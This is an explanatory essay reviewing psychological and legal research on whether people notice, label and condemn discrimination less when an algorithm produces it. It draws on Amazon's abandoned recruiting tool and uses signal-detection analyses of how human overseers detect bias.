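# Do People Notice and Condemn Bias Less When It Comes from an AI?

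## What overseers are asked to catch, and the four steps of catching it

Algorithmic discrimination is discrimination by a computer system, such as a program that ranks job applicants or a chatbot that answers questions. In a well-known case, a team at Amazon began building a recruiting tool in 2014 that gave job candidates one to five stars. The team trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the scores for software developer jobs and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, as Dastin reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018).

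Amazon edited the programs to ignore those particular terms, but this did not guarantee that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The tool also recommended unqualified candidates for all kinds of jobs, and the company disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Accounts differ on how much recruiters used the tool. People familiar with the project told Dastin that recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. In both accounts, the machine-learning specialists uncovered the bias, and Dastin does not report that any recruiter noticed it.

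Many more people are now in the position of those recruiters. Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that many American workers apply for jobs through AI screeners. She used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination. A common safeguard is to have a person check what the system produces. Anyone who does this is an overseer, whether a recruiter reviewing a shortlist or a contractor grading a chatbot's answers. The safeguard works only if overseers react to bias when they encounter it, and they may not react to a machine's bias as they would to a person's. Several experiments have found that discrimination by an algorithm provokes less anger than the same discrimination by a person, though others suggest the opposite. How much this matters for oversight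 depends on what an overseer has to catch and which part of catching it the experiments measured.

### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

Discrimination, in the broad sense used here, is worse treatment or worse outcomes for people, either because of a group trait such as sex, race or age or in a pattern that follows one. Either kind can occur without the other, but the Amazon tool is an example of both.

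The tool penalised the word "women's", so a woman who captained a women's chess club would have scored higher if she had deleted the word from her résumé. In that case, one identifiable person got a worse result because of something tied to her sex. The tool also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Because plenty of women use these verbs and plenty of men don't, no single applicant could point to a missing verb as a sign of her sex. Yet favouring those verbs would tend to lower women's scores on average.

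An overseer needs different evidence to detect unequal treatment and unequal outcomes. To see that the tool treated a woman unequally, the overseer has to know what score it would have given an otherwise identical man. To see unequal outcomes, the overseer has to compare outcomes across many applicants. A recruiter who sees only one résumé and its star rating has neither kind of evidence.

Philosophers and lawyers draw a related line between direct and indirect discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* starts from a generic definition, on which something is discriminatory if it disadvantages a victim because of a trait the victim has. "Because" can mean that the trait is among the decision-maker's reasons (the motivational reading) or just that the trait explains the disadvantage (the explanatory reading). The entry's test case is an employer who fires everyone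 shorter than 5′10″ without considering anyone's sex. More women than men lose their jobs, so the policy is indirect discrimination against women on the explanatory reading, but it isn't discrimination against them at all on the motivational reading.

An algorithm has no reasons of its own in the ordinary sense, so a person who holds the motivational reading can understand what the Amazon tool did and still sincerely deny that *it* discriminated. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, whose arguments the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, defends this position. He objects that the explanatory reading counts far too much as discrimination, such as a state's failure to raise school funding, and loses sight of animus as the central case. But the motivational reading doesn't easily account for unconscious bias, where someone disadvantages women without ever taking their sex as a reason.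 A participant in an experiment who declines to call an algorithm's output discrimination may therefore have noticed the bias but hold a definition of discrimination that excludes it.

Algorithmic decisions are also hard to fit into the existing legal categories. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, discuss emerging scholarship according to which various algorithmic decisions may count as direct discrimination under EU law, meaning different treatment on grounds of a protected characteristic. Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect*, argue that prominent cases of algorithmic discrimination belong in a third category. The difficulty comes from proxies, which are features that stand in for a protected characteristic. For example, a women's college on a résumé tracks sex so closely that penalising it is hardly different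 from penalising women, even though the program never handles a field marked "female".

In the United States, the legal status of unequal outcomes is in dispute. The Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971 that practices that disproportionately exclude minority candidates can be illegal whatever the employer intended. This doctrine, known as disparate impact, later became part of federal statute, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. In June 2026, the Department of Justice announced an opinion that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on the doctrine are unconstitutional (*Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*). The opinion does not amend the statute or end private and state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact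 Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Still, an American recruiter who notices a lopsided shortlist in late 2026 has less official guidance than before on whether she is supposed to stop it.

### Decisions and texts

Hiring, lending, parole and medical treatment involve allocation decisions, in which some people get something and others don't. A biased text allocates nothing. For example, a chatbot might claim that women are naturally less suited to engineering, or write twenty stories about surgeons and make every surgeon a man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that expression can be discriminatory even when it carries out no policy, and gives the example of a sexist slur uttered at work. But it is often unclear who the victim of a biased text is, and when the bias lies in a pattern, as with the surgeons, each story alone is unobjectionable.

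The distinction matters here because most of the experiments concern allocation decisions, while most people who judge language models' outputs read texts. These people do two main kinds of work. Developers pay raters to score or compare outputs, and use the judgements to train or evaluate models. A rater typically reads a user's request and two candidate answers, chooses the better one, and may also flag an answer that breaks the developer's written rules. Red-teamers write requests designed to make the model produce something harmful or biased, vary them until one succeeds, and report the result so that the developer can fix it. A red-teamer testing for bias expects to find some, whereas a rater may be weighing accuracy, helpfulness and tone in the same few minutes, with no particular reason to think about bias.

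### The four steps

It is easy to speak of "catching" bias as if it were a single act. It takes at least four.

- *Noticing*: the overseer registers that an output treats people differently by group, or that a run of outputs does.
- *Calling it discrimination*: she judges that the difference is discrimination, and has not come about for some innocent reason.
- *Condemning*: she thinks it wrong, or feels angry about it.
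- *Acting*: she rejects the output, marks it down, overrides it or reports it.

Suppose a recruiter is checking a screening program's shortlist of twenty candidates, eighteen of them men. She may not notice the imbalance, though if a colleague pointed it out she would recognise the discrimination, be furious and send the list back. She may notice it and assume that few qualified women applied, but add some women anyway because her manager likes a balanced field. She may call it discrimination but be unable to get angry at a piece of software, and file a report because the procedure requires one. Or she may call it discrimination and be angry, but approve the list because it is due at five o'clock. In each case one step fails and the others hold or would have held. The biased list goes through only in the first and last cases, which is a reason not to read too much into a measurement of anger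 alone.

Research on how people confront prejudice in one another has long divided the process into similar steps. *The Confronting Prejudiced Responses (CPR) model* (Ashburn-Nardo, Morris and Goodwin, 2008) applied such a scheme to workplaces. *How adults with cerebral palsy successfully confront and cope with ableism* lists the model's five hurdles as interpreting an incident as discrimination, judging it serious enough to warrant intervention, taking responsibility for responding, knowing how to respond, and deciding to do so. These hurdles assume that someone has already seen an incident. An overseer of an AI system often sees only a stream of plausible outputs, so noticing needs its own step. The general model in *The process of racial discrimination* also separates unfair treatment from the perception of it, and allows that people may overestimate the treatment, underestimate it or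 miss it altogether.

*The aversive bystander effect whereby egalitarian bystanders overestimate the confrontation of prejudice* also provides evidence of a gap between condemning prejudice and acting on it. To measure what people did, the study gave participants a message box in which they could reply to another player who had made a prejudiced remark, and three judges coded whether each reply objected. An empty box counted as not confronting. A questionnaire about how wrong the remark was would have missed that silence.

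### The standard experiment and its limits

Most of what researchers know about reactions to biased machines comes from one kind of experiment. Participants read a short story about a decision. Researchers randomly assign each participant a source label, the words that identify the decision-maker as a human or an algorithm, and keep the rest of the story the same. Participants then rate their agreement with a series of statements.

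The best-known set of experiments comes from Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*. In their basic story, an outside audit finds that AeonTech, a fictional technology company, hires almost no women for software engineering jobs, although many apply. The audit traces the cause to the first stage of screening, where either an HR specialist or a self-learning algorithm called SigmaEvalu8 scores each application from one to five stars. Participants learn that the screener "systematically gave women a lower star rating than men". The story clearly draws on the Amazon case, and two of the other experiments reuse details from that case, with the screener penalising the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". In one of these two, participants imagine that the discrimination happened at Amazon.

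The statement "The HR specialist discriminated against women" concerns the second step, and "I am outraged by the HR specialist's discriminatory actions" concerns the third. Other statements, such as "The HR specialist dislikes women", measure prejudiced motive, the ill will that an observer attributes to the decision-maker. In the algorithm condition, "SigmaEvalu8" or "the algorithm" replaces "the HR specialist".

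Random assignment is the design's main strength. If the two groups' average answers differ by more than chance would produce, the label caused the difference. It is harder to tell which aspect of the label caused it, because the word "algorithm" can evoke everything readers believe about algorithms. Bigman and colleagues mention that an algorithm can reject thousands of applicants where one administrator might reject hundreds, which ought to make people angrier, and that algorithms may be easier to correct, which might make people less angry. The difference between labels is the combined effect of all such beliefs.

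The design also cannot measure noticing, at least when the story announces the discrimination. Before participants answer any questions, AeonTech's auditors have already done the counting, compared men with women and identified the source of the discrimination. Bigman and colleagues close by warning that algorithms may make it easier for discrimination to go "unnoticed and unopposed". Their experiments bear on whether people oppose discrimination but not on whether they notice it, because anyone who read the story attentively would have noticed. A test of noticing has to show people the outputs without telling them whether they are biased, ideally in a way that separates the ability to detect bias from the readiness to report it, as signal detection theory does. The design can measure little about acting either, because participants can say that a company ought to discard its algorithm, but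 they have no shortlist to send back and no deadline.

Researchers usually report the difference between labels as Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. By convention, a *d* of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In one AeonTech experiment, outrage averaged 73.4 out of 100 for the human and 61.1 for the algorithm, with a standard deviation of about 29, so *d* was 12.3 divided by 29, or 0.42.

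The difference is real, but the two groups' answers overlap a great deal. If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the human version would be angrier than a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm version about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

Mediation analysis estimates how much of a label's effect passes through a third variable, here the prejudiced motive that participants attribute to the screener. The researcher multiplies the label's effect on attributed motive by the strength of the link between motive and outrage, then compares the product with the label's total effect on outrage. In the same experiment, participants rated the algorithm about 15 points lower on prejudiced motive, and each point of motive was associated with 0.85 points of outrage. The product is about 13 points, which accounts for the entire 12-point gap in outrage.

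The mediation analysis is less conclusive than it looks. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but participants inferred the motives themselves, and a person who is already angry may well attribute a worse motive to whoever made her angry. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that mediation gives "only limited support" to claims about causes, so they ran a further experiment to try to change the attributed motive directly. They told some participants that the algorithm came from a company known as a hostile place for women to work.

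## Noticing bias that nobody has pointed out

The participants who read about AeonTech were told about bias that auditors had already found. An overseer usually has only the outputs, most of which may be fine, and has to decide which ones to question. She can make a mistake by passing a biased output or by flagging an unbiased one. Judging her ability only by how many biased outputs she passes is misleading, because someone who flags every output will never miss a biased one.

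Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose studying this problem with signal detection theory, which describes how people decide whether something is present when the evidence is uncertain. The theory separates a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of case from their readiness to say that something is present. Langer and colleagues argue that oversight works only if overseers reliably detect errors, which include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024 and applies in stages, rests on a similar assumption and requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, overseers' duties will include detecting discriminatory outcomes, but people have trouble telling accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, especially as systems improve.

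### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose that each output makes the overseer suspect bias to some degree, depending on how much evidence of it she sees. Biased outputs tend to arouse more suspicion than unbiased ones, but the two ranges overlap, so an unbiased output sometimes looks more suspicious than a biased one. The standard version of the theory assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of output, with the same spread for both.

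Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the overseer can do no better than chance. The criterion, *c*, is the amount of evidence she needs before she flags an output. It is measured from the midpoint between the two centres, so a positive criterion means she leans towards letting outputs through.

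Both numbers come from the hit rate *H*, the share of biased outputs that she flags, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of unbiased outputs that she flags:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0, the centre of the curve, because half of the area lies to the left of it.

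If an overseer reviews 1,000 outputs, 100 of them biased, and flags 60 of the biased outputs and 90 of the 900 unbiased ones, her hit rate is 60% and her false-alarm rate is 10%. Since z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.10) is −1.282, her d′ is about 1.54 and her criterion about 0.51. Only 60 of her 150 flags, or 40%, are correct, even though she judges 90% of the unbiased outputs correctly, because unbiased outputs outnumber biased ones nine to one.

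Suppose her manager then complains about the 90 false alarms and she becomes more cautious. She can still tell the outputs apart as well as before, so d′ stays at 1.54, but her criterion rises to 0.90. She catches about 45 biased outputs and raises about 43 false alarms. A colleague has the original criterion of 0.51 but a d′ of only 1.0, perhaps because he is reading in his second language. He catches about 49 biased outputs and raises about 140 false alarms.

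| Overseer | d′ | Criterion | Biased outputs caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Judgements that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.54 | 0.51 | 60 | 90 | 87% |
| More cautious | 1.54 | 0.90 | 45 | 43 | 90% |
| Less sensitive | 1.0 | 0.51 | 49 | 140 | 81% |

The cautious overseer and her less sensitive colleague look much alike if we count only misses. Overall accuracy is a worse guide because it rises when the overseer becomes more cautious and lets 15 more biased outputs through. Someone who never flagged anything would be right 90% of the time. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on AI-assisted decisions. Researchers usually report accuracy and how often people agree with the system, but these figures don't show whether the system's design has changed how much evidence people demand.

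The two failures need different remedies. The cautious overseer can recognise the bias, so her manager could recover the 15 lost outputs by telling her that bias is common, or that nobody will hold false alarms against her. The same encouragement could bring her colleague up to 60 as well, but he would then raise about 205 false alarms. He needs better evidence, which could come from training, more time or a paired test that shows how the system treats an otherwise identical person from another group.

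An overseer who believes that machines are neutral might demand more evidence before flagging an algorithm's output, or she might read the output less closely and so have less evidence. Either could let bias through, and her employer would need to know which was happening before choosing a remedy.

All of this assumes that somebody knows which 100 outputs are biased, but Langer and colleagues point out that judging unfairness requires choosing a standard first. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) imagine a company that sells a system for selecting interview candidates and tests it for unfairness by setting minimum selection rates for minority groups. They ask whether that test binds the overseer at the firm that uses the system. Suppose the system marks a woman down for attending a women's college, and the overseer flags the shortlist for that reason even though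 it meets the minimum rates. Her flag is a false alarm by the seller's standard but a correct detection by her own.

### How well people spot unfair decisions

Psychologists have applied the terms of signal detection theory to prejudice since 1998, but until recently hardly anyone had made the measurements. Merritt (2026), in *A missed opportunity*, knew of no study that had used the theory's methods to examine how people judge whether ambiguous incidents are prejudiced. She argues that other methods mix up people's accuracy with their general tendency to see prejudice. Separating the two requires many cases, including plenty in which nothing is wrong, but most experiments on perceiving discrimination present only a few scenarios.

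Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, built a task that meets this requirement. Participants first learned how a company awarded pay raises by predicting its decisions from employees' scores on three criteria. An average above 3.5 earned a raise. The researchers then told them about complaints that a panel of supervisors had made biased decisions, and asked them to flag suspicious decisions for review. Each participant judged 256 close calls, seeing the employee's name, portrait and scores along with the panel's decision. In the first study, the panel denied raises to half of the women who deserved them and gave raises to half of the men who did not.

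In the first three studies, average sensitivity was between 1.66 and 1.78 and the average criterion between 0.14 and 0.17. A participant with these values would flag about three quarters of the unjust decisions and 15 or 16% of the just ones. Participants did well, but they had a warning and a clear rule for what each employee deserved, which few overseers have. They could have got a perfect score by doing the arithmetic and ignoring the employees' sex.

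The more useful results concern the criterion, which is how much evidence participants needed before flagging a decision. They needed less to flag a denied raise than a granted one, by between 0.24 and 0.52 standard deviations depending on the study, while their sensitivity to the two kinds of decision hardly differed. They were also slightly more willing to flag decisions that fitted the familiar story of a woman losing out or a man getting an unearned favour. If overseers of AI systems behave similarly, they will be more likely to question a program that takes stars away from women than one that gives men extra stars, although both can keep a woman from getting the job.

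The task did not show who makes the best overseer. Men were somewhat more sensitive than women, which surprised Jakob and colleagues, while women had a slightly lower criterion. The researchers suspect the difference in sensitivity reflects which men and women sign up for and finish such studies. All the participants were also white and under 50.

People did worse in an experiment that involved an algorithm and gave them no warning. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, asked 260 German speakers to try out a hiring algorithm for two jobs. For each job, participants saw eight applicants with photographs, brief qualifications and a suitability score. In the biased version, applicants with Turkish names scored ten points below equally qualified Germans and never reached the final selection. Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone whether the algorithm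 had favoured German applicants. Of the 130 people who had used the biased version, 54 said yes, as did 15 of the 130 who had used the fair one.

A hit rate of 42% and a false-alarm rate of 12% give a d′ of about 1.0 and a criterion of about 0.7. These figures describe the group, not any single overseer, since each person answered the question only once. They may also overstate how well participants noticed the bias, because the question named it and could have prompted some people to see it in retrospect. But Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that some participants may have seen the unequal scores without regarding them as bias, which would be a failure at the second step.

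Participants with more negative feelings about Turkish people were less likely to report a bias, although these feelings explained only about 5% of the variation. The analysis included everyone, including the half who had used the fair version of the algorithm, so the result could reflect either poorer detection of bias or greater reluctance to say that Germans had an advantage.

Bias may be even harder to notice in a conversation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,012 people, some of whom used a chatbot that tried to steer them towards certain products. When the chatbot actively persuaded them without a label, only 22% of users reported any bias or promotion. The figure was 15% when the chatbot also concealed the attempt, and 40% with explicit labels. The experiment tested advertising rather than discrimination, and the participants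 were shopping rather than overseeing the chatbot. Still, most of them missed persuasion aimed directly at them, and users of a biased chatbot may have no personal stake in the group it treats badly.

### Skewed training data

Some overseers check the examples a system learns from. Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, tested whether laypeople would notice a problem in such examples. They ran three online experiments, with 769 participants in total, using prototypes of an AI system that recognises emotions from facial expressions.

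The first experiment presented training images in which the happy faces were white and the unhappy faces were Black. A system that learns from such images can come to treat race as a clue to emotion. In the second experiment the problem was missing groups: participants might see only white faces in both categories, for example. The third put these cases alongside their opposites, in five conditions:

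- happy white faces and unhappy Black faces
- happy Black faces and unhappy white faces
- white faces only
- Black faces only
- no link between race and emotion

The researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally. In all three experiments, most participants said they had noticed no bias, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. Biased performance did alert people. When the system classified white people's expressions well and got Black people's wrong, participants judged it by those results and disregarded the training images.

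Sundar takes the findings to mean that people failed to see the link between race and emotion in the images. But participants were asked how the *system* treats people, so some could have seen that all the happy faces were white without realising that this would affect what the system learned. Teaching them about machine learning would address that, but people who never saw the pattern need a better way of looking at the data. The published summaries of the experiments don't separate the two groups.

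People do seem to notice some facts about training data. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), an earlier experiment with 597 participants, found that people expected more fairness and had more trust when there were signs of racial diversity in the training data or among the people who labelled it. A developer who advertises a diverse dataset may therefore gain trust from people who would not have noticed a skewed one.

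In the third experiment, which recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants, Black participants were more likely to identify the racial bias, though often only when the unhappy faces were Black. They may have been better at seeing this pattern, or they may have needed less evidence when it reflected badly on their own group. A general readiness to call systems biased is probably not the explanation, because it would have shown up in the other conditions too. Whatever the reason, the race of the overseers affected whether anyone reported the bias, and a more diverse team would not necessarily help with biases that don't reflect badly on any of its members.

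### Patterns that no single output contains

Biased performance is easier to spot than biased training data, partly because one case can reveal it. If the system labels a smiling Black man "unhappy", anyone looking at the photograph can see the mistake. In the skewed training set, every face was labeled correctly, and the bias lay entirely in how race and emotion were paired across the set.

A single story about a male surgeon doesn't show whether the chatbot is biased, and a rejection letter to a woman reads the same whether the program rejects women unfairly or she was a weak candidate. A biased system differs from an unbiased one in how often it produces such outputs, so reading one of them more carefully doesn't help.

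Even a moderate number of outputs may not be enough to reveal bias. Suppose a screening program passes 50% of men and 40% of equally qualified women. If a recruiter checks the results for ten men and ten women, there is about a 59% chance that more men than women will have passed. If the program passed 45% of each group, the chance would still be about 41%. A shortlist with more men on it is therefore very weak evidence of bias.

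How many cases would she need? A common standard asks for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists, at the 5% level, meaning a 5% chance of announcing a gap when there isn't one. The approximate number of cases in each group is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(0.5 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.6)] ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets contain the random variation in each group's results, and the last term is the square of the gap. The result is about 385, but slightly more exact formulas give roughly 390, so the recruiter needs about that many men and as many women. She would need about 1,560 of each if the rates were 50% and 45%, but only about 36 of each if they were 50% and 20%.

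Signal detection applies here too, with power as the hit rate and the 5% significance level as the false-alarm rate. For pass rates of 50% and 40%, the highest d′ anyone could reach from the pass rates alone is about 0.14 times the square root of the number of cases per group. With ten men and ten women, this limit is 0.45, which is far below the d′ of the overseers in the worked example, and training can't raise it. With 390 of each, the limit is 2.8.

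Dividing work among many people can therefore hide a bias from all of them. If 39 recruiters each review ten men and ten women, the company has enough evidence to detect the gap but no single recruiter does, so someone has to combine their results. A rater who reads one answer about a surgeon and then moves on to a question about tax also has too little evidence to detect a bias.

People can pick up a strong pattern if they see enough of it. In Jakob and colleagues' study, participants rated the panel's gender bias after their 256 decisions, on a scale from 0 (strongly against men) to 4 (strongly against women), with 2 as neutral. The average was 3.0 when the panel had discriminated against women. When the researchers reversed the pattern exactly, so that the panel discriminated against men, the average was 1.6, which is much closer to neutral. With no gender pattern, it was 2.2. Participants'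 ratings reflected both the pattern they saw and the bias they expected. Overseers could therefore underestimate an AI system's bias if it runs in an unfamiliar direction.

Surveys are also limited because patterns of bias are hard to see. In *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026), 89% of respondents recognised that AI can be biased, but only 41% could confirm that they had encountered it themselves, and 37% were unsure. One respondent said he asked ChatGPT a health question and the reply began "As you are a Black male", though he had not mentioned his race. He could identify that case because the reply stated the assumption. If the model had given him different advice based on the same assumption without stating it, he would have had nothing to report.

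### Whether the source label changes what people notice

None of these experiments shows that people notice *less* when the bias comes from an AI, because none compares an AI with a human source. In a direct test, all participants would see the same mixture of biased and unbiased outputs, but some would be told that a person produced them and others that an algorithm did. They would then have to find the bias themselves. No published experiment appears to have done this, so the existing evidence comes from studies with only some of these features.

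*Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in subject matter. The researchers showed 122 Spanish speakers gender-biased statements from Google's autocomplete function, such as "Men suppress their feelings", mixed with factual ones that people had written, such as "Women tend to hold fewer positions of power". In one condition they told participants that AI had generated some of the statements, without specifying which. In another they said nothing about the source. Participants rated how far they agreed with each statement.

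Telling participants that some items came from AI made no significant difference to their agreement with the biased statements, whose median rating was 3 out of 5 in both conditions. Serrano and colleagues suggest that people may scrutinise AI-generated content less than human content, but their results don't support this. No participants were told that a human had written anything. In the only significant effect on reading time, participants who knew that some items came from AI took about 0.3 seconds longer over the factual statements, which suggests more scrutiny. Agreement is also a poor measure of whether people notice bias, because a person can recognise a stereotype and agree with it, or disagree with a statement without thinking it biased.

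*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) has a better design, but it studies logical fallacies rather than bias. The researchers asked 505 people to judge the logic of comments on news articles. The comments all came from the same pool of 32, half of which contained a fallacy, but the labels varied. Some participants read that a human had written the comments, others that an AI had, and a control group read nothing about the source. Two other labels described mixed authorship.

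On a five-point scale of logical accuracy, fallacious comments averaged 3.35 under the human label, 2.53 under the AI label and 2.40 with no label. Sound comments got similar ratings whatever the label. The human label therefore narrowed the gap between good and bad reasoning, which looks more like a loss of sensitivity than a change of criterion, because general leniency should have raised the ratings of sound comments too. People who saw no label rated fallacious comments about as harshly as people who saw the AI label, so it seems that the human label made people less critical, rather than the AI label making them more critical.

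If discrimination worked in the same way, overseers would notice *more* bias in an AI's output than in a person's. That would fit with the finding, in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, that people recognise their own biases more readily in an algorithm's decisions than in their own. But the comparison with fallacies calls for caution. Nahar and colleagues introduced their participants to logical fallacies beforehand, and each fallacy could be found in a single comment. People who think a chatbot reasons badly may also still think it isn't biased against women, and Sundar says that people often "trust AI to be neutral, even when it isn't".

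The missing experiment would not be hard to run, because the pay-raise task of Jakob and colleagues already measures sensitivity and criterion separately. Researchers could tell half the participants that an algorithm made the decisions and the other half that the panel did. With 240 people per label, the number Jakob and colleagues aimed for in most conditions, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a Cohen's *d* of about 0.26 in either measure. A second version without the complaints would also be worth running, because a warning that decisions may be biased could wipe out any difference between the groups in how closely people look, and most overseers start work without such a warning.

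## Whether the same disparity is called discrimination when an algorithm produces it

An overseer who notices that a program passes more men than women still has to decide whether the difference is due to chance, who applied, or discrimination. Researchers have tested many times whether this judgement depends on being told that the decision came from an algorithm or a person, and their results conflict. In some experiments, people find an algorithm's decision less discriminatory than the same decision from a person, but in others they find it less fair. Some of this conflict is real, and some is only apparent because a decision can be unfair without being discriminatory.

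### Experiments in which the algorithm comes off better

Jago and Laurin (2022) ran seven studies, reported in *Assumptions About Algorithms’ Capacity for Discrimination*, and found that people expect algorithms to discriminate less than humans do because they think of algorithms as more accurate and less emotional. People who anticipated discrimination therefore became more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them.

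In *For Me or Against Me*, Choi and Chao (2024) cite a 2022 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Among respondents who saw racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring and performance reviews as a problem, 54% thought AI would make things fairer and 13% thought it would make them worse.

Someone who expects a machine to be fair could be more shocked when it produces a lopsided shortlist, so Li and colleagues asked people to judge decisions. Across seven studies with a total of 1,757 participants, people consistently saw AI decisions as less discriminatory than identical human ones, in several contexts of discrimination. The second study traced the difference to the intentions participants inferred, as they regarded the AI as neutral and the humans as selfish or malicious. The third study ruled out the possibility that people simply find AI more predictable.

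We should expect this from people who define discrimination by its motive, because a machine they regard as neutral can't have been motivated by anyone's sex or race. An overseer who thinks this way has already seen the disparity, so more data about pass rates won't change her mind. She would need a different idea of what discrimination is, or an instruction to report disparities whatever she thinks caused them.

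Bonezzi and Ostinelli reported a similar result in *Can Algorithms Legitimize Discrimination?* (2021). Their participants were less likely to see gender and racial disparities as biased when an algorithm had produced them. Bonezzi and Ostinelli argue that this is because people think an algorithm blindly applies the same rules to everybody. But a rule applied to everybody can still discriminate indirectly. An employer who fires everyone shorter than 5′10″, for example, would fire far more women than men.

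How researchers describe the algorithm also matters. In Li and colleagues' fourth and fifth studies, people saw highly adaptive algorithms as even less discriminatory, again because of the intentions they inferred. Yet a system that adapts to data can also adapt to the prejudice in it, as Amazon's recruiting tool did. By contrast, Sarial-Abi (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, reports one study of existing data and four experiments in which members of protected groups responded more negatively to algorithms that seemed to sort people into social categories as humans do. Perhaps "adaptive" makes people think of attention to the individual while "categorising" makes them think of stereotypes, in which case they might judge the same program differently depending on which word its seller uses.

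Choi and Chao studied the question from the perspective of the person who loses out, in six experiments with 2,794 participants in total. In the first, 177 students at an Asian university imagined being interns in a dispute with a same-sex colleague over who deserved the credit for a project and an offer to return. Either an HR manager with ten years' experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data settled the dispute. Participants rated how fair, unbiased and impartial the decision-maker was on seven-point scales.

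People who lost the dispute rated the AI 0.72 points higher than the manager, while those who won rated the two about the same. In the second experiment, with 421 American adults and a dispute over a bonus, the gap among those who lost was 0.53 points. Choi and Chao think that people who get what they want don't ask many questions about who gave it to them, while people who don't get it look for signs of prejudice and find fewer in a machine.

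In another experiment, participants had to do extra work because of a decision instead of just imagining one. The researchers asked 218 students to click on dots as they appeared on a screen, and told them that an AI or a research assistant would assess their practice round. They then told every student that the round wasn't good enough and that they had to do five more. Students thought the AI was fairer than the assistant. Based on a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed this to the AI seeming unemotional. Students' ratings of its objectivity didn't explain the effect on their later performance.

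Choi and Chao report their results in scale points. If the groups were roughly equal in size, the standard errors imply a Cohen's *d* of about 0.6 in the first experiment, 0.4 in the second and 0.2 in the last. The best estimate is probably 0.2, because the last experiment was the largest, with 1,092 participants from around the world, and was one of the two they registered in advance.

None of these stories mentions discrimination, and participants couldn't check whether the loser of a dispute deserved to lose. The experiments show that participants gave an AI more benefit of the doubt when the facts were unclear, not that they would excuse a bias someone had demonstrated.

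### Experiments in which the algorithm comes off worse

Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, left much less room for doubt. They showed 179 Americans ten loan applicants, one at a time, with a prediction of whether each would repay. Some participants read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and others that a statistical model had. Participants guessed whether each prediction was right, then learned whether the applicant had repaid.

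Five of the applicants were men and five were women, and four of each had repaid. In the biased version, the predictor was right about all the men but gave the four creditworthy women only about a 5% chance of repaying. In the unbiased version, it also made four such mistakes, but about two creditworthy men and two creditworthy women. Nobody told participants that the predictor was biased, so the experiment comes close to directly testing whether people notice bias, though nobody asked them to look for it.

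At the end, participants rated the model as less fair than the analyst (*d* = 0.33) and were less willing for their own bank to use it (*d* = 0.53). The two labels made no such difference until the first mistake, and the gap that followed was wider if the mistake came from the biased version. In that version, fairness ratings fell further for the model than for the analyst (*d* = 0.43). In the unbiased version, the differences between the two were not statistically significant. Mok and colleagues conclude that people punish an algorithm more than a human for a biased mistake.

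That conclusion is less certain than the overall gap. In the biased version, the predictor's first mistake is always to expect a creditworthy woman to default. About half the participants in the unbiased version would have seen much the same first mistake, since two of the four mistakes concerned women. The predictor's sexism only becomes apparent over several applicants. The groups were also small, with about 45 people for each combination of label and version, so each of these differences could be off by about 0.4 in either direction. The differences in the unbiased version ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 depending on the question, and they were also unfavorable to the model.

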